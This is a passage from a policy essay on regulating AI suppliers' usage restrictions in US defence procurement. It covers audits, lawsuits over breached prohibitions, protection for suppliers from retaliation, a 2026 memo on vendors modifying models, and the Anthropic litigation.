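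Audit rights would address a different problem, which is that the supplier cannot see what happens on a closed network. An army has good reason to refuse a supplier's auditors, because they would learn about its operations and could accuse it of a breach during one. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog that reports to Congress, could check compliance with the named prohibitions instead. This would be safer but less independent, since a president can remove inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. An auditor would also need records to inspect, and the targeting rules in the US defence bill would help to create them.

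Legislation could let people outside the contract sue when a customer breaks a prohibition meant to protect them. Portland's ordinance, which lets an injured person seek a court order, is a modest model. Congress would also have to waive the government's immunity to allow such suits against federal agencies, and people would still have to discover that an agency had profiled them.

Companies have a strong objection to a right to sue over breached restrictions if it also applies to suppliers. Suppose one supplier bans bulk profiling and another says nothing about it. Only the first could be sued for failing to enforce its ban, so its lawyers would advise deleting it. Congress could avoid this by letting people sue only the customer, or by holding a supplier responsible only when it knew of a breach and did nothing. The second option might still encourage suppliers not to look for breaches.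 A minimum prohibition on every supplier would remove the advantage of saying nothing, but Congress would then be writing the restriction itself.

Protection from retaliation would help suppliers that negotiate with governments. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups argued that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a national security finding. They wrote that if an agency can skip the safeguards in § 4713, such as 30 days' notice, "the procurement framework Congress built protects no one", and companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk. A statute could let agencies reject a supplier's terms but forbid them to punish the supplier in unrelated business.

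A procurement officer would object that buying a logistics system with software from 40 companies might mean reading and tracking 40 usage policies, and that any supplier left out could allege retaliation. A June 2026 presidential memo also went further than Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. Constantin reports that it requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on.

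The memo's rule about changes could form one side of a workable bargain between suppliers and agencies. Suppliers would state their limits in a standard form when they bid and could not add to them during the contract. In return, an agency could refuse any bid because of its limits but could not try to drive the supplier out of other work. The agency would still need some power over subcontractors, since Claude reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products. The law could let it exclude a model, after giving written reasons and notice, from a system whose tasks the limits would prevent, such as targeting software, but not from a contractor's payroll office.

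Officials could still give a lawful reason for a decision they had made out of anger, and a judge would have to decide which reason was real. In the Anthropic litigation, two courts looked at much the same events and disagreed about the officials' real reason.
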